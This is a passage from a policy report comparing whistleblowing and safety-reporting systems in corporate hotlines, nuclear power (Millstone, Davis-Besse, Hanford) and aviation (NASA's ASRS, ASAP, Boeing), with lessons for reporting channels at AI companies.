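It is harder to show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Stubben and Welch argue that if serious problems drove both, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits, but they had fewer. That counts against the theory that many reports simply indicate a bad company, but it doesn't rule out a third factor that raises reports and lowers lawsuits. For example, a new chief executive who takes complaints seriously might publicize the hotline, which would increase reports, and also train managers better and treat customers fairly, which could reduce lawsuits even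 if nobody read the reports.

Companies with active hotlines were older and more profitable, and among the larger companies, those with weaker corporate governance were less likely to use their hotlines actively. Researchers can adjust only for differences they can measure. Causation could also run in the other direction if a company that expects to be sued discourages staff from putting complaints in writing.

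Stubben and Welch found no sign that active hotlines led to more reports to regulators, which may reassure executives who fear that inviting complaints will encourage people to take them elsewhere. They also did not report that active hotlines led to fewer such reports, which is a little surprising if hotlines resolve problems that staff would otherwise take to the government.

A better test would introduce or improve hotlines at randomly chosen companies and then measure the harm. The Bangladeshi experiment on garbled reporting didn't measure whether harassment fell, and the study of unemployment benefits concerned complaints to a regulator. For internal hotlines, the correlation with lawsuits probably reflects some real benefit, but the size of that benefit is unknown.

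### Why staff stay silent

All of these data cover only cases in which someone decided to report. Soltes lists the main reasons found in research for why others don't: they fear retaliation, reporting takes time and effort, and they don't want to turn on colleagues or friends. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* adds that a low number of reports may mean that staff consider reporting futile. The case studies of whistleblowers described earlier found fear and a sense of futility about equally often.

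Anonymity reduces the fear of retaliation but does little to change the belief that reporting is futile. In a laboratory experiment, *Influences on Students’ Decisions to Report Cheating* compared anonymous and named channels and found no significant difference in how often students reported. Rewarding students for their group's test scores instead of their own increased reporting. The students already reported at high rates and had no boss who could block a promotion, so the experiment probably understates how much anonymity increases reporting at work.

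An internal reporting system may do more harm than good if the organization punishes misconduct weakly. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) tested such systems in a laboratory setting where punishment was mild and hesitant, which the article describes as usual in practice. It warns that a company may then appear to comply with the rules while misconduct remains common. An AI company that confirmed a missing test and did nothing about it would have the same problem, because the next person to notice one would expect a report to change nothing.

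Staff also can't report problems they don't know about. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model by researchers Zheng and Lin Nan. In the model, a manager discovers a defect, such as a safety flaw, and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it externally. The manager shares the information if the reward for external reports is moderate, but too large a reward can reduce reporting and leave serious problems unresolved. The model concerns external rewards, but a manager who fears internal reports could similarly let fewer people see test results.

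#### How companies treat anonymous reports

About half of reporters withhold their names. The median share was 55% among NAVEX's customers in 2025, and a competing vendor, Safecall (2026), reports 56% across all its cases. Soltes found that 13% of his 250 companies discouraged anonymity in their codes of conduct, for instance by warning that they might not be able to investigate an anonymous report thoroughly. These companies were more likely to have characteristics that predict weak financial controls, and tended to have more recent regulatory violations. They may have wanted names so that they could solve their problems faster, but discouraging anonymity could also lose them reports that they needed more than other companies did.

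Companies substantiate anonymous reports less often than named ones. The median rates among NAVEX's customers in 2025 were 34% and 50%. Factors other than dishonesty could explain the gap. People more often stay anonymous when they allege harassment or discrimination, which are hard to prove, than when they report a privacy breach. In the median organization, only 31% of anonymous reporters logged back in, so most questions from investigators probably went unanswered. Some investigators may also make less effort when no one is waiting for a reply, but the figures can't separate that from the other explanations.

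Anonymity doesn't seem to fully explain differences in substantiation rates. At the median organization, 71% of web reports and 50% of telephone reports were anonymous, yet companies substantiated 39% of web reports and 33% of telephone reports. Perhaps people describe a problem more carefully in writing. Welch also argues, in NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, that secondhand reports are more credible than people had thought. A report from an employee who only heard about a missing safety test may therefore still be worth taking seriously.

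### What carries over to safety frameworks

Fear and a belief that reporting is futile probably affect AI engineers much as they affect bank clerks, so the research on why employees stay silent should apply fairly well to AI companies. Soltes's findings about broken links and unanswered messages should also apply, because those failures don't depend on what is being reported. An AI company using the same vendors could easily make the same mistakes.

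The evidence on accuracy applies only partly to AI safety frameworks. Nearly half of NAVEX's reports concern workplace conduct, such as harassment and incivility, and ACFE's cases all concern people who took or misused their employer's resources. The rules in those areas are mostly clear. For example, a clerk may not pay invoices to a fake company. A report that a required test is missing resembles these cases, but a report that testers barely tried to draw out a model's abilities is closer to Soltes's parking lot case, in which companies gave opposite answers on the same facts.

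Timing is a larger difference. A typical fraud in ACFE's survey lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. If a hotline shortens a fraud from 17 months to 12, the company avoids five months of losses. The same improvement would not help an engineer whose model ships in a week. Companies in NAVEX's data took a median of 28 days to close a case in 2025, up from 21 the year before. That is reasonable for a complaint about a rude manager, but at that pace a report about the missing test would be closed three weeks after the model shipped.

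Measures of harm, such as lawsuits and losses, are the least useful ones to apply to AI safety hotlines. Suppose that releasing the model without the biological-weapons test creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. In 999 cases out of 1,000, there is no catastrophe or lawsuit, and a company that ignored the engineer has the same record as one that listened. Lawsuits or losses would reveal the difference only after the hotline had failed to prevent a catastrophe. A company would learn more by measuring whether it ran the test before the release and how many days passed between the report and the decision.

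### How many framework reports to expect

An AI company with 3,000 employees might expect about 30 reports a year, since organizations of that size in NAVEX's data receive about one report per 100 employees annually. Most of the reports would concern pay, managers and colleagues.

No one has published what share of reports would concern the safety framework. The closest category is product quality and safety, which makes up 0.69% of NAVEX's reports. At that rate, the company's 30 reports a year would include about 0.2 framework reports (30 × 0.0069), or one every five years. An AI company talks about safety far more than a supermarket does, so the true share could easily be ten times as high, but that would still mean only about two framework reports a year.

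If reports arrive independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of a year with none is *e*^(−*λ*). The last column below uses this formula to show how a year without framework reports should change a company's estimate of whether its hotline works. It assumes the company initially thought the hotline was equally likely to be working normally or to be broken, meaning that no framework report would ever arrive.

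| Share of reports about the framework | Expected per year | Chance of none if the hotline works | Chance that it is broken, after a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69%, as for product quality and safety | 0.2 | 81% | 55% |
| 2.3%, as for accounting and auditing | 0.7 | 50% | 66% |
| 6.9%, ten times the first row | 2.1 | 13% | 89% |

In the first row, a year without reports hardly changes the company's estimate, which rises from 50% to 55%. In the last row, it is a serious warning. The company doesn't know which row applies to it, so it can't tell how worried to be. A count of zero also doesn't put a low upper limit on the true rate, because a hotline that averaged three framework reports a year would still have about a 5% chance of receiving none in a given year.

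The numbers are even smaller for the people who matter most. At one report per 100 employees a year, the eight people who can open the folder of biological-weapons results would together file one report of any kind about every 12 years. No statistic from a group that small could show whether its members feel free to speak.

The total number of reports is more informative. Even at 0.3 reports per 100 employees, near the bottom of NAVEX's range, the company should receive nine reports a year on all subjects, and the chance of receiving none would be about 1 in 8,000. A year with no reports would therefore be strong evidence that staff didn't know about the hotline, didn't trust it or couldn't get through. A broad channel like OpenAI's has this advantage over a narrow one like Anthropic's, which doesn't get a steady flow of complaints about pay and managers that would show it works.

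A company with a narrow channel could instead test it as Soltes did. It could ask an outsider to use a personal computer to report a fictitious missing test, with only the board knowing in advance, and time how long it took for someone to read the report, ask a sensible question and look in the folder for the test. Within a week, the exercise would show whether a report could reach someone able to delay a release, which the company might otherwise wait five years to find out. It wouldn't show whether real employees dare to report.

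## Employee concerns programs in nuclear power

An employee concerns program is an office at a nuclear plant where workers can report safety concerns outside their management line. The office tracks each concern until it is closed. Every American nuclear plant has such a program, according to an executive quoted in The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021). These programs are a closer precedent for AI companies than most corporate hotlines, because workers use them to report breaches of written safety requirements, including breaches that may never cause harm. Their failures are unusually well documented because the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), publishes many of its findings.

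### How a program handles a concern

Most problems don't go through the employee concerns program. A worker who finds a leaking valve normally tells a supervisor or files a report in the plant's corrective action program, which separately tracks faults in equipment and procedures. The concerns program is for people who don't want to use those routes or have tried them without success. One operator's intake page, *Nuclear Employee Concerns Program*, offers employees and contractors confidential or anonymous reporting through EthicsPoint, the NAVEX system described earlier.

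The owner of Millstone, a Connecticut plant with three reactors, rebuilt the plant's employee concerns program in 1997. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (1998) describes the new program's three steps. First, a trained interviewer wrote down the concern, checked the wording with the worker, and could try to settle the matter informally. The interviewer kept the worker's identity confidential even if the worker hadn't asked for that. If the concern remained open, staff classified it and recommended a plan to the program's director. An investigator then determined whether the concern was substantiated and kept the worker informed.

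If a technician reports that nobody ran a required test on a backup pump, the program should put this ahead of a complaint about shift schedules, because safety significance sets the priority. Someone also has to decide whether the pump still counts as working and whether the company must notify the NRC. At Millstone, a case was "resolved" once the company had approved a plan to fix the problem, and "closed" only after the company had carried out the plan. An AI company could adopt the same distinction, so that a report about a missing biological-weapons test would stay open until someone had run the test.

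The technician can also go to the NRC at any time. The NRC can fine the company for retaliation, but it doesn't recover lost wages or jobs for individuals. To get either back, the technician has to file a complaint with the Department of Labor.

### Which parts are rules

*Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), a policy statement by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sets out the agency's expectation of a "safety-conscious work environment", where employees feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation. Much of what companies do to create this environment is voluntary.

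| Practice | Status |
|---|---|
| Not retaliating against workers, including contractors' staff, for raising safety concerns | Binding rule (10 CFR 50.7 and similar sections) |
| Posting instructions for complaining to the NRC and the Department of Labor | Binding rule |
| Maintaining a safety-conscious work environment | Expected, not required |
| Running an employee concerns program | Optional |
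| Raising a concern with the employer before, or at the same time as, telling the NRC | Expected of workers, not required |
| Keeping a worker's pay and benefits in place during a retaliation dispute | Optional |

The NRC's position on reporting internally first is close to the SEC's. A draft of the statement put more weight on the worker's duty to inform the employer, but the agency cut that passage after critics objected that it would discourage people from going to the NRC. In the final version, the NRC warns that it will closely examine any case in which a company punishes someone for bypassing internal channels.

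Nuclear employers may choose to protect a worker's pay during a dispute over alleged retaliation, and the NRC calls this a holding period. It is a precedent for AI companies to let an engineer's equity keep vesting during such a dispute without conceding that they retaliated.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) suggests that companies set deadlines for handling concerns according to their safety significance, give feedback to anonymous reporters, offer an appeal and interview people who leave. It also advises companies to treat a worker's prompt report of their own error as a mitigating circumstance. It suggests that senior managers check, before a dismissal, whether the supervisor seems to be in an unnecessary hurry and whether the stated reasons match the worker's earlier appraisals.

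None of this advice is binding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission once considered a standardized approach with warning signs to monitor and remedies it could impose, possibly through a rule. In 2004 it denied a petition for a rule on manager training. A company can therefore run a poor concerns program without breaking a rule, as long as it doesn't retaliate.

### Millstone before 1996

Millstone's owner, Northeast Utilities, already had a Nuclear Safety Concerns Program when the plant became the industry's best-known case of retaliation. In 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a $100,000 fine for two violations, including the harassment of Paul Blanch, a supervisor who had raised a potentially significant safety issue. The investigation ran from December 1989 to August 1992, according to the NRC's *NRC Staff Proposes To Fine Northeast Nuclear Energy Company $100,000* (1993).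 A second $100,000 fine followed in July 1994 over the treatment of an engineer.

The third case concerned a contractor's radiation protection technician. In its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (1996), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission doubled the usual $50,000 penalty because the company had not found the violation itself and had not yet carried out many of the improvements it promised.

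Northeast's managers had known about the problem for years. The company's own reviews since 1991 had found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns. In January 1996, another review found that many of the same problems remained because the company had not followed the earlier recommendations effectively. Meanwhile, people were taking an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC.

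The reactor shutdowns put far more pressure on Northeast than the fines for retaliation did. By the end of March 1996, all three reactors were shut down because of technical problems and doubts about whether the plant matched its safety documents, and in June the NRC ruled that none could restart without the Commission's permission. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) reports that repair costs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the company. The NRC also imposed a then-record fine of $2.1 million for accumulated safety problems.

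### The order for outside oversight

On October 24, 1996, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*. Before restarting any reactor, Northeast had to write a plan for handling safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and hire an independent organization to oversee it. The order gave the overseers free access to the site and required them to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften a report before the regulator saw it.

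If a worker brought them a concern directly, the overseers were instructed to encourage the worker to tell the company or, failing that, the NRC. If the worker refused to tell either, the overseers had to pass the concern to the NRC themselves.

Northeast proposed a firm called Little Harbor Consultants. The NRC interviewed each team member, checked that none had worked on the activities they would oversee, and required sworn statements of financial independence. The contract barred Little Harbor from working for Northeast for 12 months after the oversight ended, which removed one reason to write flattering reports.

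Northeast expanded the concerns program from three or four full-time people to about 25. It also created an oversight panel of employees, including some who weren't managers. The panel surveyed about 300 people every quarter and reported to the head of the nuclear business, and the restart required its approval. An AI company could give a similar panel a say in whether a release goes ahead while a serious report is open, although its members would need access to the relevant safety information.

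### How the NRC judged the recovery

Northeast had to show that employees would raise concerns, that managers would resolve them, that the concerns program worked when managers didn't resolve them, and that the company could spot parts of the plant where people were afraid to speak up. Little Harbor graded the plant on 12 attributes of a strong safety culture, on a scale from red to green. It interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998.

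The NRC's 1998 assessment contains these figures:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns brought to the company | 96 in 1996 | 199 in 1997 |
| Allegations taken to the NRC | 71 in 1996 | 74 in 1997 |
| Average rating of managers, from 1 to 8 | 4.71 in November 1996 | 5.80 in November 1997 |
| Areas with a troubled work environment | 33 in mid-1997 | 9 in March 1998 |

The company received 57% of all concerns in 1996, 73% in 1997 and 82% in the first two months of 1998, counting a concern twice if someone also took it outside the company. The company substantiated about 55% of the concerns it received in each full year, so the increase doesn't seem to have come from weaker reports.

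The volume was also high by corporate standards. Millstone received up to 7.7 concerns per 100 people in 1997, based on the roughly 2,600 employees and contractors who answered the November survey. The median for organizations of similar size in NAVEX's recent data is about 1. At 7.7 per 100, an AI company with 3,000 staff would get about 230 reports a year, compared with about 30 at the median rate.

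Some of the other evidence was weaker. The NRC noticed that Northeast had changed its criteria for listing an area as troubled, which made the fall in listed areas from 33 to 9 hard to interpret. The agency was also inconsistent about outside allegations. In 1996 it took 42 a year as a sign that the company's own program didn't work, but in 1998 it decided that 74 a year, the most at any American plant, did not by itself indicate failure. The NRC argued that management was now urging people to speak, and that other recovering plants had seen the same pattern. That is plausible, but it means that almost any number of outside allegations could be consistent with a recovery. The growing share of concerns that went to the company is better evidence because it could have fallen.

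### Dismissals while the overseers were there

In the summer of 1997, when Little Harbor was already on site, two contract workers lost their jobs after questioning the manual for the plant's motor-operated valves. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff Proposes $88,000 Fine Against Northeast Nuclear for Discriminatory Action* (1999), their supervisor recommended the dismissals and the department's manager supported them. A senior officer, the contracts department and the legal department all failed to question the decision. Several people outside the workers' immediate team could have stopped the retaliation, but their review did little good because nobody asked whether the workers had raised a concern.

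According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties*, the concerns program's investigators and Little Harbor separately found that the dismissals were retaliation, and Northeast told the commission in September. Northeast withdrew the dismissals and offered the workers their jobs back. It then set up a board of senior managers to check serious disciplinary action for signs of retaliation before it was taken.

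The NRC still proposed the fine in 1999, partly because Northeast hadn't trained its contractors' supervisors in the rule against retaliation. Unlike SB 53, the NRC's rule protects contractors' staff, and the agency can penalize both the contractor and the plant's owner.

### Restart and the older cases

In April 1998, NRC staff found the program ready for Unit 3 to restart, although Little Harbor was still evaluating the company's responses to 40 of its 111 recommendations. The Commission gave permission in June, and the unit restarted in July. In the NRC's *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1999), the staff recommended ending the oversight, citing sustained performance and a substantial fall in allegations to the NRC over the previous four or five months, but also warned of "some fragility" in the programs. The Commission lifted the order early that year, and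 Unit 2 restarted in May, according to NEAC, a Connecticut advisory council on nuclear energy.

Northeast wanted to keep Little Harbor as an occasional auditor, which meant dropping the 12-month ban on future work. The NRC agreed because the firm had been suitably critical and local people trusted it. But the ban was most valuable as a promise made in advance. If future overseers expect a regulator to waive such a ban, they have a reason to stay on good terms with the company they oversee.

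The NRC was meanwhile reconsidering some of its own decisions. After its inspector general questioned how staff had handled dismissals at Northeast, an independent team reviewed three older cases and found enough evidence that the company had discriminated against three employees in 1993 and 1995. It didn't find enough in a case involving three dismissals in 1996. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report of Review* (1999) sets out the four things an investigator has to establish:

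1. The employee raised a safety concern or did something else the rule protects.
2. The employer knew about it.
3. The employer took an adverse action.
4. The employer did so because of the concern.

The fourth, that the manager acted because of the concern, is the hardest to show because managers rarely admit it. The team thought it was enough for the concern to play a meaningful part in the decision, even if the manager also had a legitimate reason. This standard would help an AI engineer who reports a concern and then gets a poor review that includes some fair criticism. OpenAI's exception for performance management makes it less clear what happens when a manager has both motives.

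The team recommended no enforcement because Northeast had since reformed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission nevertheless cited the company and a former vice president for violations and reprimanded four managers, but it imposed no fine, according to its *NRC Announces Enforcement Actions for Discrimination at Millstone Based on Independent Review* (1999). At least one of the employees had waited almost six years for that finding.

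Workers at other plants with concerns programs have since been afraid to speak up. In 2016 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority about a "chilled" work environment among operators at its Watts Bar plant. The NRC also substantiated similar allegations about the operations department at the St. Lucie plant in Florida, according to its *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*.

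### Davis-Besse and the concerns that went nowhere

In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant run by FirstEnergy, found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the high-pressure coolant at that spot. Staff had recorded warning signs earlier, but nobody had acted on them properly.

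Staff had noted boric acid deposits on the lid for years. Rust particles had clogged the filters of radiation monitors so quickly that workers had to keep replacing them. As early as 1990, plant staff had proposed cutting larger openings in the structure above the lid to allow inspection and cleaning, but managers repeatedly put off the work.

These concerns were lost after they entered the plant's ordinary systems. People cleaned up deposits or changed filters, but the company didn't trace these symptoms to a common source. Counting the reports a hotline received or closed would not have revealed the problem. The equivalent at an AI company would be several evaluators separately reporting odd results from the same model, and someone closing each report after rerunning the test.

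The NRC also missed the danger, although it had inspectors stationed at the plant. In late 2001 it wanted vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse keep running until mid-February. The reactor then stayed shut for two years.

### Hanford, where reviewers disagreed

At the Hanford site in Washington State, the contractor Bechtel is building a plant to turn radioactive waste into glass. The Energy Department, not the NRC, oversees the project's safety. The department is also the customer, so it has its own reasons to want the work finished.

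In 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, a research manager for the subcontractor URS, listed unresolved technical problems at the Hanford waste treatment plant, including doubts about whether its tanks would mix the waste safely. He lost his place on the project within days. He said this was retaliation, while the companies said his work there was ending. URS's new owner settled his lawsuit for $4.1 million in 2015 without admitting fault.

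An Energy Department review in 2010 found that most, but not all, of the people it interviewed felt able to raise concerns. In June 2011 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the department, concluded that managers at the department and the contractor had suppressed technical dissent. The department accepted the board's recommendations but not all of its findings, and Bechtel disputed the charge of suppression. A second department review, in early 2012, found that a significant number of staff were reluctant to raise safety concerns.

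The first two findings could both have been true. Most workers never have to tell a manager that an expensive design may not work, so they can honestly say they feel free to speak. The board focused on how managers had treated people who had raised that kind of concern.

### Differing professional opinions

The dispute about Hanford's tanks was largely among experts, and an investigator looking for a broken rule may not be able to settle that kind of dispute. The NRC has a procedure for its own staff who disagree with the agency's decisions. An employee who disagrees with a draft decision can attach a written objection to it. Once the agency has taken a position, the employee can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of people who weren't involved in the decision then studies the argument, and the employee can propose one of the panel's members. A senior manager reads the panel's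 report and makes a written decision, which the employee can appeal.

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The NRC rejected his opinion and his appeal, but it gave him a reasoned answer that outsiders could later read and criticize.

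Staff may not trust such a procedure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) cites surveys in which many NRC employees feared reprisal and were unwilling to contradict the agency's official conclusions. The group often criticizes the NRC. The surveys covered the agency's culture in general, so they don't measure how well the procedure works, but they suggest that the NRC has had trouble creating the environment for its own staff that it expects at plants.

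If an AI engineer thinks testers barely tried to draw out a model's abilities, this procedure would suit the complaint better than a misconduct investigation. OpenAI's review of safety concerns already uses experts, but the reporter has no right to propose one or to appeal. The main obstacle is that a panel may need months, so before a release the company would have to use a faster version of the procedure or hold the model back.

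### Which conditions AI companies share

Millstone's recovery depended heavily on a regulator that could inspect its employee concerns program. NRC staff read 18 case files in one review, and after May 1998 they visited about every three weeks. The agency also posts monthly statistics on the allegations it receives, so outsiders can compare plants. SB 53 provides no comparable inspections, and METR had far less access when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

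The NRC could also keep the reactors off until the concerns program improved. A frontier developer in California risks a civil penalty for breaking its framework, but SB 53 doesn't give the state the power to block a release until the company repairs its reporting channel. The three $100,000 penalties at Millstone suggest that modest fines are a poor substitute for that power. A company's board could decide to block releases until the channel is repaired, but it could also reverse that decision whenever a competitor launched a model.

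Nuclear power and AI differ less in their technical standards than they first seem to. A nuclear worker can compare the plant's equipment with its license and detailed safety analysis. The NRC's investigation of Unit 1 began with a mismatch of this kind, in how the plant refueled and cooled spent fuel. An AI engineer can check for a missing test in the same way. But an AI company can rewrite its framework without a regulator's approval, and there is much less agreement about how hard testers should try or what result is dangerous. For these questions, the procedure for differing opinions is more useful than the experience of nuclear concerns programs.

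Long careers probably helped too, although the Millstone records don't show whether they did. Workers who stay at a plant for decades see what happened to the last person who complained, which hurts a bad program and eventually helps a good one. They may also have more to lose by reporting, because few other employers need their skills. AI engineers can usually find another job more easily, but they may leave before they learn whether a report led to anything. Millstone's employee panel repeatedly surveyed a core group of 40 to 50 people to see how attitudes changed. At an AI company with high turnover, such a group would shrink quickly unless the company kept surveying people after they left.

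## Safety reporting in aviation and aerospace

American aviation has two programs that protect people from punishment for mistakes they admit. One sends reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses. The other sends them to a committee of representatives from the airline, the union and the regulator. Neither program does much for an engineer who objects to a manager's decision, and both Boeing and NASA have handled such objections badly.

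### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

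The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to an agency that couldn't punish them, so it asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976.

A pilot who misreads a clearance and flies 500 feet too low can report the mistake to NASA on a form with a detachable strip for their name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the form within five working days, and one may telephone the pilot with questions. The report is confidential during this stage. NASA then makes it anonymous by returning the strip with a time stamp, removing everything that could identify the pilot, and destroying the original.

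The time-stamped strip is valuable to the pilot because the FAA may learn of the error in some other way, for example from a controller. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
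3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. The pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA also promises not to seek the reports or use them for enforcement, except for those that describe crimes or accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

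NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports. It generally receives more than 10,000 a month, but received 8,846 in February 2026. Pilots sent 69% of the February reports and mechanics 3%. Pilots may report more because the FAA's offer is more useful to them, since their errors often show up on a controller's screen.

#### Whether the reports lead to fixes

NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so its analysts send alerts to whoever can fix it. By April 2026 they had sent more than 8,150, or about one for every 280 reports. In 2023, an alert about confusing taxiway markings led the Los Angeles airport to promise a larger painted warning in a better place. Another alert led the FAA to discover that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern. In a third case, at Charlotte, the airport already knew about the problem. NASA presents all three as successes,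 so they don't indicate how often an alert leads to a fix.

NASA says the reports also contributed to larger changes, including collision-avoidance equipment and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which forbids nonessential conversation during critical phases of flight. Accidents had also revealed some of the same problems, so it is hard to tell how much the reports added. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

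A similar clearinghouse could help AI developers. If one company found that popular evaluation software silently skipped some tests, the others would want to know before their next release. But while a pilot who reports to NASA is hard to identify among thousands of daily flights, there are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers might easily guess which company an unnamed report came from.

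### A committee of airline, union and regulator

The FAA first published guidance on Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs) in January 1997, according to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*. A company sets up a program by signing an agreement with the FAA and with its employees' union, if they have one.

Suppose a mechanic realizes that they followed an out-of-date page of the maintenance manual. Under the process described in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the mechanic reports the mistake to the company's program manager, who passes the report to a committee made up of a company manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector. The committee decides whether the report qualifies, interviews the mechanic if necessary and chooses a remedy, such as retraining. If the mechanic completes it, the FAA takes no action. The company can't use the report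 to discipline the mechanic, and the retraining should not appear in the mechanic's personnel file.

The committee decides by consensus, meaning every member must find the result acceptable, even if some would have preferred another. If the members can't agree on a report about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept it. The union therefore takes part in deciding who gets immunity, but it can't block the regulator's decision.

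The committee rejects reports of reckless or intentional violations, and reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. If a report appears to involve any of those last four, the FAA and the company can use all of it against the person who wrote it. If the committee rejects a report only because the violation was reckless or intentional, the FAA can use the basic facts, such as the flight number and the apparent violation, to start its own investigation. Someone who isn't sure whether the committee would call their conduct reckless therefore takes a risk by reporting it.

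A report may also implicate a colleague who hasn't reported anything. The committee can invite the colleague to submit a report and receive the same protection. If the colleague doesn't submit one, the matter goes to the FAA. Once one person reports a mistake, the others involved therefore have a reason to report it too.

| | ASRS | ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| First recipient | NASA | The company's program manager |
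| Who learns the reporter's name | NASA's analysts, until they return the strip | The program manager, and the committee unless the manager redacts the name |
| What the reporter gets | No FAA fine or suspension | No FAA action, and no company discipline based on the report |
| What the reporter must do | Report within ten days | Complete any corrective action |
| Power to fix the problem | None | Can recommend changes, which the company may decline |

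If the mechanic's error reveals a wider problem, such as a poor system for updating manuals, the company can decline the committee's recommendation, but the reason must be entered in the program's database. An AI company could adopt this rule with little effort. An engineer whose concern the company rejected would then at least know that a reason was on file.

Evidence that ASAP reports lead to fixes is harder to find, because the FAA protects it from disclosure. Local FAA managers summarize each program's safety improvements every quarter, and each committee checks once a year whether its remedies worked, but outsiders can't read the results. In October 2026, the FAA extended similar secrecy to information that companies share through a government-industry safety partnership (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The FAA argues that companies would otherwise hold back sensitive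 information. As a result, the public has to trust the participants' own judgment of how well these programs work.

### Boeing's Speak Up channel

Boeing's engineers are more like AI evaluators, since they report problems in a product that their employer wants to ship. The company introduced its Speak Up channel in 2019, the year of the second fatal crash of its 737 MAX. Speak Up takes confidential and anonymous reports about safety, quality and compliance.

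Congress responded to the crashes by ordering an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, and drew on over 250 interviews. In the FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, it described several problems with internal reporting:

- Employees didn't understand which reporting system to use, or when.
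- They distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their managers.
- The panel couldn't verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved what managers heard.
- The company didn't consistently tell reporters what had become of their reports.
- Managers who decided pay, promotions and discipline could also have to investigate reports from within their own reporting chain, which made some employees afraid to report.

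The panel paid particular attention to the more than 1,000 Boeing employees who check the company's work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had moved them under separate management to protect their independence, but some said their leaders' behavior had changed or that they had received new assignments they hadn't asked for.

The panel relied mainly on interviews, so its findings are good evidence that these problems existed but not of how common they were. Boeing told CNN that it had taken important steps but "there is more work to do", according to 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. In *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

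#### John Barnett and Sam Salehpour

Two Boeing employees became widely known for complaints they had first raised inside the company. John Barnett, a quality manager at the South Carolina plant that assembles the 787, said that workers had left sharp metal shavings near flight-control wiring and fitted defective parts to aircraft, and that managers ignored his warnings. He also alleged that a manager had marked him down in a performance review for documenting violations by email.

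Barnett left in 2017 and filed a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor. Its investigators sided with Boeing, and he appealed. Boeing said it had addressed the quality issues he raised and that they did not affect the safety of its aircraft. But a 2017 FAA review had supported part of his account, finding that the plant had lost track of at least 53 defective parts. Barnett took his own life in March 2024, while he was in Charleston to give evidence in the appeal.

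The following month, the engineer Sam Salehpour said publicly that workers had forced sections of the 787's fuselage together and left gaps that could shorten the aircraft's life. He said Boeing had ignored his internal complaints, threatened him and moved him to another program. Boeing defended the fuselage, citing tests that had simulated far more flights than an aircraft makes in its lifetime, and said it prohibited retaliation. It also said that employee reports had "exploded" and that this was "what we want" (Koenig, 2024, *Boeing fights off fresh whistleblower allegations*).

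Boeing's answers dealt mainly with whether the aircraft were safe. An aircraft can be safe even if a company punished someone for questioning its safety, so the test results do little to settle the claims of retaliation.

#### Reports after January 2024

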